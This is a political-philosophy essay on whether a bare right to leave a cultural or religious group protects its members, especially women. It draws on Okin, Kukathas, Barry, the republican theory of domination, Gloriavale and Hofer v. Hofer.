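A simple bargaining model shows how this works. Suppose a husband and wife living together have 100 units of money and comfort to share. If they parted, he would have 40 and she would have 10. These are their *outside options*, the value of the best life each could have elsewhere, minus the money and comfort used up in leaving. Living together gives the couple 50 more units than living apart. If they split that gain equally, he gets 65 and she gets 35.

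Now suppose she finds a job, so that she too would have 40 on her own. The gain from staying together falls to 20, and splitting that gain equally leaves each of them with 50, so she is 15 better off even though she hasn't left.

In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, an October 2001 talk that shared its title with her earlier essay, Okin applied Hirschman's idea to divorce. In India, as she described it, a Muslim husband could divorce his wife at any time, while a wife needed serious cause and a religious judge's permission. In Israel, Orthodox law governs divorce for all Jews, including secular ones. A wife cannot remarry until her husband agrees to give her a bill of divorce, and some wives or their families face extortion to get it. A husband who can leave more easily has the upper hand throughout the marriage, in decisions large and small. Okin added that even equal divorce laws tend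 to favour husbands, because men usually have more of the skills and experience that employers pay for.

Kukathas could accept the Indian and Israeli examples and keep his position. In both countries the state gives legal force to the religious rules that keep the wife from leaving, which his formal right of exit forbids. The examples support the link between exit and influence, but they don't show that a formal right is too weak. Okin's remark about equal divorce laws better supports that claim, because it describes a wife who is legally free to leave but still bargains from a worse position.

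The same reasoning extends from marriages to whole communities. Leaders who know that a woman could leave have a reason to listen to her if they want her to stay. Zion Pilgrim could leave Gloriavale more easily than most of the women there, but this gave him no influence because the leaders were happy to see him go. They depended on the women for every meal and every load of washing. If those women had been able to leave, they could have asked for a lot in return for staying.

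Some evidence supports the link on a larger scale. *Escaping the Patrilocal Trap* reports that countries generally become more egalitarian as divorce becomes more acceptable, because husbands are less likely to expect impunity. But it describes women's ability to threaten to leave as one part of a broader cultural change, so the pattern does not show the effect of easier divorce alone.

### What Okin wants the state to do

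In the 2002 article, Okin demands that liberals make any group right conditional on women's realistic ability to leave. She had asked for more elsewhere. In 1998 she opposed public money for Ultra-Orthodox schools. She also wanted the state to make clear that it would not tolerate coerced marriage, through education if possible and punishment if necessary. In her 2001 talk, she said that any group seeking official recognition in a liberal society should have to reform its teaching and practices to meet basic standards of equality between men and women.

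The argument from exit supports some of these proposals much better than others. It plainly supports schooling for girls and protection from forced marriage, and it also supports equal divorce law, partly because of the effect on women's influence. But it gives no reason to make a church stop teaching wives to obey their husbands if the women who belong to it have degrees, savings and friends elsewhere, because they can realistically leave.

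Okin had a separate reason for wanting the teaching to change. She thought it unjust to make women choose between equal treatment and their culture when men so rarely face that choice. This argument is about equality, so it would apply even if leaving were easy. A toleration liberal such as Galston can therefore accept her account of exit and still reject her conditions for recognition.

Okin cannot answer Kukathas by proposing to withhold group rights, because his theory gives groups no special rights to begin with. To refute him, she has to show that the state may interfere with a group that has asked it for nothing, which is harder to justify than refusing a subsidy.

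Kukathas opposes special rights for cultures partly because their elites and their ordinary members may want different things. In 1998, Okin asked why he drops this worry when he argues that the state should leave groups alone. He would annul a forced marriage only if the bride appealed, and Okin objected that parents would take this to mean they may coerce a daughter "if they can get away with it".

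### Kukathas on gender

In his 2001 lecture, Kukathas sided with multiculturalism but agreed with Okin that it is in tension with feminism. Some of her other critics denied that tension. His fullest reply to her, *Exit, freedom and gender*, came out after she died in 2004, so she never answered it.

*Claves para superar las deficiencias del principio de salida simple* (Martínez Vera, 2013), a Chilean law thesis critical of that chapter, summarizes its main claims. Kukathas thinks that change should come from inside the group, and that the women who suffer under its rules are responsible for bringing it about. He also denies that a bad situation calls for intervention. He argues that the worse a woman's situation is, the stronger her incentive to leave, and that the ability to leave follows from the incentive.

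The claim about incentives is partly true. Standtrue left Gloriavale alone, with little preparation for life outside, and people elsewhere have fled worse places with less preparation. But a group can increase its members' desire to leave while reducing their ability to do so. If parents take a girl out of school at 14, they give her a reason to go and make it harder for her to live anywhere else. Martínez Vera similarly objects that Kukathas assumes abilities which many people never had the chance to develop. The call for change from within has the same weakness, because if Okin is right about influence, it leaves reform to the members whom the leaders can most safely ignore.

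Kukathas is more persuasive when he turns to affection. He quotes a letter from May 1899 in which Raden Adjeng Kartini, a young Javanese noblewoman, says she could break the old traditions if it were not for a stronger bond, "the love I have for those who gave me life". The 17-year-old in Okin's story might have said the same. No school or shelter would have loosened that bond for either of them, and it would be strange for a state to try to weaken a daughter's love for her parents. If such love counts as an inability to leave, almost nobody with a happy childhood has a realistic right of exit from the group they grew up in.

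Okin needs a way to distinguish a daughter who stays because she is attached to her family from one who is unable to leave, and comparing daughters with their brothers partly provides it. Sons love their parents too, but the families she describes do not ask them to prove it by leaving school. The daughter's love may be entirely her own, but her family still asks her to give up more for it than her brothers do. This is a good reason to call her treatment unfair, but it is less certain that it also makes her unable to leave.

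### Women who defend their culture

Many women support the rules that Okin criticizes. Bhikhu Parekh, a political theorist who replied to her essay in Boston Review, says it is patronizing to treat them all as victims of indoctrination, though he grants that some are. He mentions university-educated white women in Britain who converted to Islam partly because they preferred its view of women. In France and the Netherlands, some Muslim girls chose to wear headscarves to school to reassure conservative parents and to show white boys how they expected to be treated. Parekh thinks these girls were using a tradition in a sophisticated way while also changing it. He adds that some societies treat women as inferior when they are young and revere them as grandmothers, so a single verdict on women's position there would be too crude.

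In the same forum, Okin replied to the point about older women. She said it is hard to question rules that have shaped one's whole life. A woman who has put up with them may feel a need to impose them on the next generation, and her standing often depends on having raised obedient children and grandchildren. So Okin wanted young women in particular to take part in any negotiation over group rights.

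This explains why an older woman's support might be poor evidence that the rules are good for her granddaughter. It doesn't show that any particular grandmother is mistaken about her own life, though Okin sometimes writes as if it did. In 1998 she described women in some cultures as absorbing a sense of inferiority "virtually from birth", the kind of remark Parekh had in mind.

The argument from exit does not need such remarks. Parekh's British converts are convincing witnesses for Islam because they were women with degrees and other lives open to them, so nobody has to look for false consciousness in them. If a woman at Gloriavale had the same alternatives and stayed, her saying she was happy would carry similar weight. Okin's realistic right of exit would make it easier to take women at their word, which Parekh ought to welcome.

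### Outsiders who judge a culture

Parekh also argues that nobody can measure inequality between the sexes beyond a certain point, so a state that makes group rights depend on it has no clear standard and plenty of room for missionary zeal. He would demand "respect for certain basic rights, but go no further". He warns that a community that outsiders constantly harass and ridicule is likely to "panic, close ranks" and lose the confidence to reform itself.

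In *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, the literary theorist Homi Bhabha objects that Okin makes whole communities look uniform by relying on criminal cases in which immigrants blamed their culture for rape or murder. This is a reasonable complaint about some of her examples, since defendants have a strong incentive to exaggerate what their culture permits.

Okin rejected some feminists' charge that criticism from outside is intellectual colonialism. Her best evidence was the United Nations conference on women held in Beijing in 1995. In its programme, the conference said that states must protect women's rights whatever their cultural systems, and called on them to eliminate traditional practices that violate those rights. Okin took this as proof that thousands of activists from poorer countries had reached conclusions close to her own, while academics in richer ones were still worrying about imperialism.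 She added that male elites around the world often answer complaints by saying "But this is our culture."

The Beijing programme shows that Western outsiders are not the only people who object to these practices. It gives less guidance on which government should act against them, or how. Parekh's worry about measurement can be partly answered, because the ability to leave is easier to observe than equality in general. An official can find out when girls leave school, how old they are when they marry, and whether they have money of their own. The effects of upbringing remain hard to judge, so Parekh's objection still applies to them.

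### When the state is the oppressor

Spinner-Halev (2001), in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State*, asks who would carry out the reforms. He calls a group oppressed when its members suffer violations of their basic freedoms, severely reduced economic opportunities, or heavy discrimination by public institutions. His examples include Muslims in India and Israel, and Native Americans. He argues that a state that has oppressed a group commits a further injustice if it overrides the group's rules for the good of its women. The group has no reason to trust the state. Imposed reform is also likely to fail, since people who feel under attack hold on to their identity more strongly. He cites the disastrous results of forcing indigenous peoples to assimilate, which included taking children from their parents, as Australia did.

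His main case is one that Okin also used. Shah Bano was an Indian Muslim whose husband divorced her after more than 40 years of marriage. He claimed that under Muslim law he owed her only three months' support. India's Supreme Court ordered him to keep paying. Muslims protested across the country, and in 1986 Parliament passed a law that reversed the decision. Okin saw this as a victory for religious law over women's equality.

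Without defending the husband, Spinner-Halev points out that the ruling came amid riots against Muslims and Hindu demands to take over a historic mosque. The judges had also offered their own interpretation of the Koran and called for a single civil code for all religions. Many Muslims saw the ruling as an attempt to absorb them into Hindu culture. He contrasts this with Egypt, where women gained the right to leave a marriage with little protest. The Egyptian reform was close to what Okin wanted, and he thinks people accepted it because a mostly Muslim legislature passed it.

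Spinner-Halev acknowledges that some Muslim women's organizations in India supported the Supreme Court. In such a case, a state that defers to "the community" is siding with whoever protested loudest. He therefore proposes that democratically accountable representatives, instead of clergy, decide a community's family law. He also wants the state to educate all girls and help women find work. These measures would make exit realistic, so his disagreement with Okin is narrower than it first appears. He rejects her demand that a group change its marriage law before the state recognizes it, at least when the group is oppressed, but he does not object to giving its women the means to leave.

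Spinner-Halev is less convincing about how easy leaving is. He says that a woman can leave a Native American tribe without needing a visa or a plane ticket or having to cross an ocean, and that if tribes refused women an education and humiliated them, many "would undoubtedly flee". Kukathas makes the same claim about incentives. Here Spinner-Halev ignores how a lack of education would hurt a woman's chances outside the tribe. He is more careful about India, where Muslim couples can choose secular law when they marry but seldom do. A bride may fear that asking for it would look like mistrust, and other Muslims may see it as treachery.

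His objection covers only communities with a history of oppression by the state, and Gloriavale, whose trust was tax-exempt until September, would have difficulty claiming such a history. Even an oppressed group may not violate its members' rights to physical security and subsistence. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, rejects the choice between state intervention and a bare right of exit. She argues that this choice seems unavoidable only because scholars have overlooked the state's part in making women vulnerable inside their groups.

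### What depends on facts about particular cultures

Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, says that Okin and Kymlicka disagree less about philosophy than about facts, mainly how often and how badly group rights harm women. The same is true of much of the wider dispute. Okin claims that most cultures aim to control women, and that some minority cultures do so more than the societies around them. If she is wrong about a particular group, her fourth and fifth premises fail for that group.

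Immigrant communities can also change within a generation. Spinner-Halev notes that almost all of Olsen's immigrant girls said they would be less strict with their own daughters, and he cites research showing that most immigrant communities in the United States become more egalitarian after one or two generations. He thinks Okin should worry more about long-established religious groups with their own schools, preschools and camps. On that view, Gloriavale is a better example for her than the Californian families she chose, although change over generations does not help a girl whose parents have just arrived.

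Okin's third premise does not depend on any of this. If a right protects only those who can use it, then people who differ in their ability to use it have unequal protection, whether they are women, Ultra-Orthodox boys or converts who gave away their savings. The bargaining model does not depend on culture either, since it requires only that the two sides need each other and that one would lose more by parting.

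Facts about girls' schooling would not settle the disagreement over that premise. Kukathas thinks the right of exit has fully served its purpose once nobody claims any authority to hold Standtrue, even if she could not survive a week outside. But many liberals also use the right to answer critics of Gloriavale, saying that its rules are tolerable because the women could always leave. The strength of that defence depends on the women's actual chances of leaving.

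## Whether high exit costs make a member unfree

Kukathas holds that what a woman would lose by leaving Gloriavale does not make her any less free to leave. He and Will Kymlicka debated this in *Political Theory* in 1992, in Kymlicka's reply to his article on cultural rights and Kukathas's rejoinder. Kymlicka thought that a bare freedom to leave was not enough for people whose community had kept them from learning to question it. Kukathas answered that people can freely take on large risks.

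In his 2003 book, Kukathas argues that a person is free to do something if nobody coerces her into not doing it. A cost can make the action unwise, but she is still free to take it. So a member who would lose a great deal by leaving is free to decide whether leaving is worth the loss. In a passage that Mises Review quotes, Kukathas grants that leaving can be extremely costly and adds, "The magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom."

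In his example, as Baccarini and Perhat report it, an employer raises a worker's pay so that she won't resign. The rise gives her more to lose by resigning, but it would be absurd to say that the employer had wronged her.

The example establishes less than Kukathas needs, because the worker's life elsewhere would be just as good as it was before the rise. Parents who take a girl out of school also widen the gap between staying and leaving, but they do it by making life outside worse. Baccarini and Perhat illustrate this by continuing Meliha's story. She now knows that better communities exist and wants to join one, but the journey would probably kill her, and if she survived, she would have no skills for living there. They object that her community's own practices have made every life she could leave for miserable.

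### Costs and threats

A robber who demands money at gunpoint also attaches a cost to refusing. Kukathas cannot say that the victim remains free just because she can decide whether to bear that cost. He could not say it about a law that jailed people for leaving a church either, since the formal right of exit rules out using force or law to keep members in. He therefore has to distinguish costs that coerce from costs that don't, and he has ruled out using their size to do so.

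Libertarians usually hold that a threat is coercive only if carrying it out would violate someone's rights. The robber has no right to do what he threatens, while the employer may pay her staff what she likes. Whether leaders coerce a member can therefore depend on who owns what. The trust owns the houses at Gloriavale, so leaders who told a woman that she could not keep her room after leaving would not be coercing her. They would be coercing her if they threatened to keep wages that were legally hers, even if the room was worth more to her than the money. Kukathas leaves disputes over property to the facts of each case, but on this definition he cannot say who is free to leave until those disputes are settled.

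The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti rejects such definitions. In *The free market, force and choice* (2004), she says that Robert Nozick's rights-based accounts of freedom and voluntariness, which he uses to defend the market, are implausible. Suppose a community owned the only road to the highway and refused to let leavers use it. Its leaders would be exercising a property right, so such a definition would imply that the members trapped there were free to leave.

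Kukathas could instead define coercion as any deliberate obstruction, whoever owns the road, but then some costs do limit freedom. The philosopher G. A. Cohen pointed out that a lack of money exposes a person to interference, because if she boards a train without a ticket, the conductor will put her off. A leaver with no money will meet the same obstruction from bus drivers and landlords. But much of what Standtrue stood to lose did not involve obstruction. Nobody obstructs a woman by declining to eat with her, and a poor education can keep her out of work without anyone blocking her way. Kukathas can still claim that costs like these do not make a member unfree.

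### Olsaretti's two cities

Olsaretti agrees with Kukathas that someone can be free to leave a place even if leaving would kill her, but denies that this settles whether she stays voluntarily. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) retells her example of two women in two cities. Daisy wants to leave her city but stays because she knows she would die in the surrounding desert. She is free to leave because nobody prevents her, but she stays non-voluntarily because every alternative would be fatal. Wendy is not free to leave her city, because an impenetrable wire fence surrounds it. She still stays voluntarily, since she is content there and the lack of alternatives is not her reason for staying.

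*Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (Bornschein 2022) sets out the definition behind the example, on which a choice is non-voluntary if and only if a person makes it because she believes that her alternatives are unacceptable. The standard of acceptability is objective, and going without food, water or shelter would fail it. Colburn explains that if each person could set her own standard, someone who thought champagne the only acceptable drink would not be responsible for drinking it.

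One objection to an objective standard is that cultures disagree about what a decent life is. Baccarini and Perhat answer with a list from the political theorist Brian Barry: pain, hunger, imprisonment and mutilation. People everywhere have used these to punish their enemies, and could not have done so unless their enemies also thought them bad. Barry also criticized academics who regretted the end of smallpox in India because the goddess Sittala Devi, who protected people from the disease, no longer had a purpose.

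Colburn's account largely supports Kukathas's claim about magnitude. Colburn judges each alternative on its own merits and calls it unacceptable only if it involves a harm too serious to reasonably expect someone to bear. A banker who would lose nine-tenths of her income by resigning, but could still live comfortably, stays at the bank voluntarily. Similarly, a young woman who could find a bed and some income outside Gloriavale might be staying voluntarily, even if leaving would mean losing nearly everyone she knows. Colburn only sketches what counts as serious harm, so it is unclear whether losing one's family is bad enough by itself. A mother has more to fear from leaving, because he also counts harm to people whose well-being she treats as her own.

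The definition refers to beliefs because people act on what they think their alternatives are. Colburn imagines a bank manager, Hilda, who opens the safe because she thinks a robber's gun is loaded. The gun is empty, so she could have refused, but she still acts non-voluntarily. Meliha was in Hilda's position when she thought she had nowhere else to live. If a decent place had been within reach, someone could have given her an acceptable choice by telling her about it.

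Fear of hell is a harder case. Standtrue believed that breaking her lifelong promise meant damnation. If she was right, leaving was far worse than Daisy's desert, and if she was wrong, she resembled Hilda. Either way, a woman who stays only because she fears hell stays non-voluntarily. A state that wants to help her cannot tell her the threat is empty without taking a position on hell. The same is true of anyone who remains in an ordinary church out of dread, and few liberals would want the state to inquire into that.

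Colburn's further restriction makes matters worse, because he holds that moral reasons never make a choice non-voluntary. A strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning may think she has no acceptable alternative to jumping in, but nobody would deny that she acts voluntarily. On his view, a choice is non-voluntary only when the prospect of serious harm is the person's sole reason for it.

Fagan draws on Sawitri Saharso's research on abused wives in Hindu communities in the Netherlands. These women have the same legal right to divorce as anyone else, but a woman who leaves her husband will probably lose her place in the community, and shame may keep her parents from taking her back. Fagan quotes a Hindu woman who says that religion teaches a wife that "her husband is her god". A wife who stays only because she would otherwise be destitute stays non-voluntarily. If she also stays because she believes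 it is her duty, Colburn counts her choice as voluntary. So a community can turn a non-voluntary stay into a voluntary one by teaching a woman that she ought to put up with her husband. That seems a good reason not to judge a group solely by whether its members stay voluntarily.

Voluntariness still matters for responsibility. Olsaretti (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, a reply to Colburn's article of the same name, says that others can hold people responsible for their choices, and expect them to bear some of the resulting burdens, only if those choices were voluntary. Anyone who tells Meliha that she chose her life and must live with it ignores this condition.

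Even if a member is not free to leave, her leaders may not be to blame. The philosopher Gordon Barnes described a guide who meets a lost traveller in a desert and offers to lead the way out. The traveller has no real choice but to follow, yet the guide does nothing wrong. Olsaretti replied that the case would be different if the guide demanded ten years' work at subsistence wages, because the guide would then contribute "intentionally and avoidably" to a forced choice. Bornschein, who reports the exchange, is doubtful, since the guide did not get the traveller lost. Leaders who keep girls out of school cannot use this defence, because they helped make it hard for those girls to leave.

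Bornschein also warns against a blanket refusal to enforce agreements that people make because they have no acceptable alternative. Very poor people could then hardly make binding contracts, which would make it harder for them to escape poverty. Similarly, a court would not help Meliha by declaring her membership void while she still had nowhere to live.

### "Love it or leave it"

Green thinks that Kukathas's rejoinder to Kymlicka missed the point. People may freely take on substantial risks, but a member who is free to take such a risk may still need other rights against her group.

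Green observes that members who complain about a group's rules may hear that they should "love it or leave it". Liberals do not accept that answer from a government, so they can accept it from a group only if leaving the group is much less risky than leaving a country.

Leaving Gloriavale may be harder than leaving New Zealand. A New Zealander can move to Sydney, work there, keep her citizenship and ring her mother every evening. For many people that would be easier than what Standtrue did. But if New Zealand's government began to jail its critics, it could not justify this by saying that people are free to move to Australia.

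This example suggests that even Green's demanding condition may not be enough. Leaving New Zealand is fairly easy for many of its citizens, but that does not take away their other rights. A toleration liberal therefore has to find some further difference between states and groups. One possibility is that a state rules everyone born in its territory, while a church brings together people who share a purpose, but Pearl Valor was born at Gloriavale and never joined it, and its members live on the community's land. Kukathas would find it especially hard to use this difference because he thinks that a national society and the society of states differ only in degree. He might accept that no state or group has to offer its subjects more than a way out, but most liberals who invoke the right of exit would not.

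In *Krytycznie o „wyjściu”*, a Polish article critical of the whole idea of a right to exit, Dudek (2014) writes that members of a group become partial citizens when the state does not protect them because they could leave. They can get the full set of civil rights, which other citizens have unconditionally, only by giving up their community. Dudek suspects that governments like this arrangement partly because doing nothing saves them money.

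### Depending on the leaders' goodwill

A member's position can be bad even if she is free to leave and stays voluntarily. Republican political philosophers, whose tradition goes back to ancient Rome, explain why. According to *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026), the Romans used *dominatio* for the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will, and contrasted it with the independence of a free person.

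A slave's kindly master may never give an order she dislikes, but he could start tomorrow. Republican theorists call this *domination*, which means being subject to a power that its holder can use at will, whether or not he uses it. Taylor (2016) describes liberty for Pettit as immunity from arbitrary power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists disagree about whether power has to be exercised to count as domination. If it does, the slave with the kindly master is not dominated, which is hard to believe.

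Frank Lovett, another republican, uses exit costs to explain dependence. A worker who can walk into an equally good job has little to fear from a bad-tempered employer, but someone who would lose her house and family by leaving will put up with much more. For Lovett, she is dependent even if she could leave, provided that leaving would mean unreasonable losses and the other side can interfere in her life as it likes. The Overseeing Shepherd may have been gentle when he told Standtrue that God wanted her to make cheese, but she had very little protection if he changed his mind.

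On the republican account of freedom, unlike Kukathas's, the size of the exit cost matters. Even the pay rise in Kukathas's example may make a worker more dependent, because a woman who earns far more than anyone else would pay her has a reason to tolerate an unreasonable boss. But a republican need not object to the rise. If the employer may dismiss her only for good cause, and a tribunal will hear her case, the boss has much less power to abuse.

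The people in these examples get different answers to the three questions.

| Person | Free to leave? | Stays voluntarily? | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy, who would die in the desert | Yes | No | Only if someone in the city can treat her at will |
| Wendy, content behind her fence | No | Yes | Yes, if someone controls the fence at will |
| Fatima, content in her village | Yes, for Kukathas | Yes | Yes, if her husband can treat her as he pleases |
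| Meliha, once she wants to leave | Yes, for Kukathas | No | Yes |
| A convert with a degree, savings and friends elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

Fatima's entry under voluntariness can be challenged. Her reason for staying is not that her alternatives are unacceptable, so she passes Olsaretti's test. But she may not know she has any alternatives, and Colburn thinks a person in that position probably cannot act voluntarily.

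Lowering exit costs reduces domination but doesn't always remove it. *‘I’m Outta Here’* (2021), an article on exit in republican theory, argues that rights of exit and low exit costs can be essential protections against dependence, but that they serve the wider ideal of non-domination only under certain conditions.

If a group's leaders give everyone who leaves a car and three months' rent but can withdraw the offer whenever they like, leaving costs a member little, but she still depends on their goodwill. To be free of that dependence, she needs a means of leaving that the leaders do not control, such as a legal right to support or her own savings. Their power over her also has to end when she leaves. Marian Guinn left her church easily enough, but the elders still sent their charges against her to four other congregations.

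A member also needs somewhere to go where nobody will have the same power over her. *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* argues that workers can have reasonable alternatives and still be dominated. For example, a worker may be able to leave any employer but unable to live without one. Similarly, a wife who could move easily among a hundred villages that all gave husbands complete authority would still have a master in whichever she chose. This is a serious problem for the archipelago, which allows every island to make the same rules.

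Lovett supports an unconditional basic income so that a worker whose boss dominates her can always leave the labour market. A monthly payment in Standtrue's own name would have covered a bus ticket and probably a room. It could not have replaced her family, so leaders who decide whether relatives may speak to someone who has left would keep much of their power.

### What staying proves

In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens telling him that any citizen who dislikes the city may take his property and leave, and that a citizen who stays has agreed to obey. Locke used a similar idea to explain why people who never promised to obey a government must still obey it while they enjoy its protection. David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language cannot freely choose to leave his country. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship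 asleep and would drown if he jumped, and who therefore does not consent to the captain's rule by staying.

Kukathas can accept Hume's point about consent because he asks only for acquiescence. But he still needs members not to reject their group's practices, and the main evidence outsiders have of this is usually that members stay. That evidence is much weaker when exit costs are high.

Suppose that 60 of a community's 100 women are content and 40 would rather live elsewhere. If leaving is easy, perhaps 36 of them go, and about 94 per cent of the 64 who remain are content. If leaving is so hard that only four go, about 63 per cent of the 96 who remain are content. An observer who had guessed 60 per cent beforehand would then learn almost nothing from seeing them stay. Francis (2017) similarly argues in *Exit Legitimacy*, a study of legal orders, that rights of exit make consent easier to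 ascertain and more genuine.

The second part of Francis's claim matters because the 60 contented women are not entirely reliable witnesses either. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes how people can come to want what their society demands of them as a form of self-preservation. Really having the required preferences is safer than pretending to have them, since a pretender may slip up and be punished. If leaving is nearly impossible, a member has even more reason to become content. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whom Fagan quotes, concludes that consent which "reflects lack of capacity or opportunity to do anything else" cannot make an arrangement legitimate.

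This does not entitle an official to dismiss what a particular woman says. The figures do not show which of the 96 are content, and many may have excellent reasons to stay. But an official who wants to leave the group alone cannot cite the 96 as proof that its members find its rules acceptable.

Staying would be much better evidence of consent if leaving were easier. In a discussion of Michael Otsuka's book, Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004) reports his suggestion that respect for people's choices would require others to accept even oppressive societies as legitimate if their members had viable ways out. Otsuka offers this as a thought experiment and does not use it to defend any existing regime.

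Even then, a member who stays has judged only that her group as a whole is better than the alternatives. A Catholic woman with a good job and many friends outside the church may stay for its worship and charity while thinking that it ought to ordain her. Her staying is good evidence that she prefers this church to no church, but somebody would have to ask her whether she accepts the rule about ordination, and she would have to be able to answer without risking her place.

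## Which exit costs a group may impose

A Catholic woman who left the church would miss it even if she had a good job and many friends outside it. Leaving almost any group worth joining involves some loss, so a liberal who wants members to have a realistic way out cannot demand that leaving involve none. The liberal has to decide which exit costs a group may impose, and a simple model helps to distinguish the possibilities.

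A member stays in a group as long as

*life inside ≥ outside option − exit cost.*

Here the outside option is the best life open to her after leaving, before subtracting the exit cost. (The figures for the husband and wife in Okin's bargaining model were net of that cost.) Suppose her life inside is worth 100, the best life outside is worth 80, and the exit cost is 50, so leaving would give her 30. The leaders can lengthen her hours and restrict her friendships until her life inside is worth only 30, and she will still have no reason to leave. They can therefore add burdens worth 70, compared with only 20 if there were no exit cost.

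Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, reached a similar result by turning Hirschman's ideas into a game. Leaders and members divide something of value, say 100 units, and both sides lose if the members leave. Leaders make disorganized members a single offer, equal to what they would get by leaving. Members who bear the cost of organizing can bargain, and they get that amount plus half of what the two sides gain by staying together. If leaving would bring the members 30 and the leaders 20, disorganized members get 30 and organized ones get 55.

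Suppose the leaders make leaving harder, so that members would get only 10 from it. Disorganized members then get 10, and organized ones get 45. Members are worse off whether or not they organize, but organizing now gains them 35 instead of 25. Gehlbach concludes that leaders usually want to suppress *voice*, meaning attempts to change a group from within, but may not want to suppress exit, because members who cannot leave have more reason to organize. In his model nobody leaves, since the members are identical and everyone knows what everyone else wants. Real leaders may be glad to lose a critic, as Gloriavale's were when Zion Pilgrim left.

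Gehlbach also considers loyalty that makes leaving painful, which he treats as a tax on exit. Members who feel this loyalty are worse off because leaders can concede less to them. Leaders can therefore benefit from an exit cost they did not create.

### When a large gap is innocent

In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Brian Barry pointed out that even if members would be much worse off leaving a group than staying, this does not by itself show that the group has wronged anyone. The group may simply be good to belong to.

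| Change | Life inside | Outside option | Exit cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 50 | 70 |
| The group opens a good clinic for members | 130 | 80 | 50 | 100 |
| The leaders take girls out of school | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| The leaders penalize anyone who leaves | 100 | 80 | 80 | 100 |

Each change widens the gap to 100. Nobody would ask the group to close its clinic so that members had less to lose by leaving, and the pay rise in Kukathas's example is acceptable for the same reason. The other two changes need to be justified because they make leaving worse without improving anyone's life inside the group.

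The clinic can still be bad for a member later. Once it is open, the leaders could add burdens worth 90, which would reduce the value of her life inside to 40. She would stay, because 40 is more than the 30 she would get by leaving, even though it is far less than the 100 she started with. A group can therefore acquire this kind of power legitimately and then misuse it.

### Barry's three classes of cost

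Barry sorted exit costs by what a state can properly do about them.

*Intrinsic costs* are losses of goods that only the group can provide. An excommunicated Catholic loses the sacraments, and if she still believes in them, this may be the worst thing that has ever happened to her. The state can do nothing about it, because ordering a bishop to readmit her would not restore her standing with God as she understands it.

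*Associative costs* come from other people's lawful choices about whom to spend time with. Old friends may stop inviting a former member to dinner, or cross the road to avoid her. Fining them for this would override the same freedom of association that allowed her to leave. Barry therefore thinks the state should not interfere with these costs.

*External costs* are losses that a group has no right to impose. If an employer sacks a bookkeeper for leaving his church, she loses her income for a reason unrelated to her work. Barry thinks the state should forbid this.

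Economic boycotts need a different remedy. Suppose a baker leaves a church to which most of his customers belong, and the elders tell members to buy their bread elsewhere. The state cannot force people to buy from him, but Barry would allow it to make the church compensate him for the trade he loses. Members could then keep avoiding his shop without ruining him. If the boycott costs him 2,000 dollars a month and he needs a year to find new customers, the church would owe him 24,000 dollars.

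These remedies fit the rest of Barry's liberalism. In *Liberalism and Membership*, a review of the book, Mitnick (2002) explains that Barry wants a single status of citizen, with equal legal and political rights. Barry therefore denies that justice requires exempting religious groups from general laws. A law against religious discrimination at work would protect the bookkeeper even if her employer believed God wanted her dismissed. Mitnick objects that Barry's theory restricts freedom of association too much. This objection has less force against Barry's treatment of exit, because he would let a church condemn its former members and keep them out.

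Barry's external costs resemble the losses that Locke said excommunication could never impose. They are hard to identify when a church owns its members' houses. If a parish lends its minister a house and asks for it back when he resigns, few people would call that an abuse. Gloriavale's leaders could compare themselves to the parish, but most members did not come there to take a job.

### Where shunning belongs

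The political theorists Jacob Levy and Steven Mazie object that shunning fits more than one of Barry's classes. In strict Amish communities, members may not eat at the same table as a shunned person or do business with him. A carpenter who leaves such a community loses the company of his friends, which is an associative cost. If he still shares their faith, he also loses the fellowship of believers, which is an intrinsic cost. If his neighbours bought most of the furniture he made, he loses his living as well.

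Barry could reply that a single act often causes several losses and that the state can treat each separately. It could order compensation for the furniture and do nothing about the dinners. This is a good answer in the carpenter's case, because his accounts show roughly what he has lost.

It is harder to decide which exit costs a group may impose on people who depend on friends and relatives for practical help. A mother who leaves the group may lose the help of a sister who used to look after her children for free. She now has to pay a nursery, but her sister has only declined to see her. If the state demanded compensation, it would be penalizing the sister for choosing whom to see, but without compensation the mother might be unable to go to work.

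It also matters why the sister stays away. Barry protects associative costs because people should be free to choose their company. If the sister avoids the mother because she disapproves of her, she is using that freedom. But if the elders have threatened to shun anyone who speaks to a leaver, the sister may want to call and be afraid to. Suppose the mother has 40 relatives in the group, of whom 10 want nothing more to do with her and 30 would visit if they didn't fear being shunned. Freedom of association explains why the state should leave the 10 alone, but it gives much less support to the threat that keeps the other 30 away.

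A state that tried to ban the order to shun would face the same difficulty, because the elders enforce it by threatening to withdraw their own company, which they are also free to do. Opala's ruling in Guinn's case left a church free to shun a former member without her consent, and it is hard to see how a liberal court could have decided otherwise. The state can therefore do something about the income people lose by leaving, but very little to keep their relatives in contact with them, even though many would gladly give up the income for that contact.

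### Hofer v. Hofer

Members of a Hutterite colony, a Christian farming community, own nothing individually. The colony feeds, clothes and houses them, pays for their medical care, educates their children and supports them when they are too old or ill to work. It does not pay wages that they could save.

In *Hofer v. Hofer*, decided by the Supreme Court of Canada in 1970, several Hutterites had been expelled from a prosperous Manitoba colony after joining the Radio Church of God, and they asked for a share of its assets. According to Esau (2003), in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes*, the court upheld the expulsions and held that the former members had no claim to a proportionate share. Canadian judges in such cases look for the terms of the trust under which a church holds its property. The colony held its land for the use of its members, so people who had ceased to be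 members had no further right to it.

Justice Pigeon dissented. He thought freedom of religion includes the freedom to abandon a religion, and that a church may not make rules that take this freedom away from its members. In his view, it was almost impossible for people in a Hutterite colony to give up their faith, because they would lose everything they lived on.

Kukathas's formal right of exit would not have helped the men, since nobody was trying to keep them. But the state was still involved in the dispute, because the colony had the backing of Canadian law when it made its members leave with nothing. Esau points out that when one side of a church wins the property, a court can order the other side to leave and use force if necessary.

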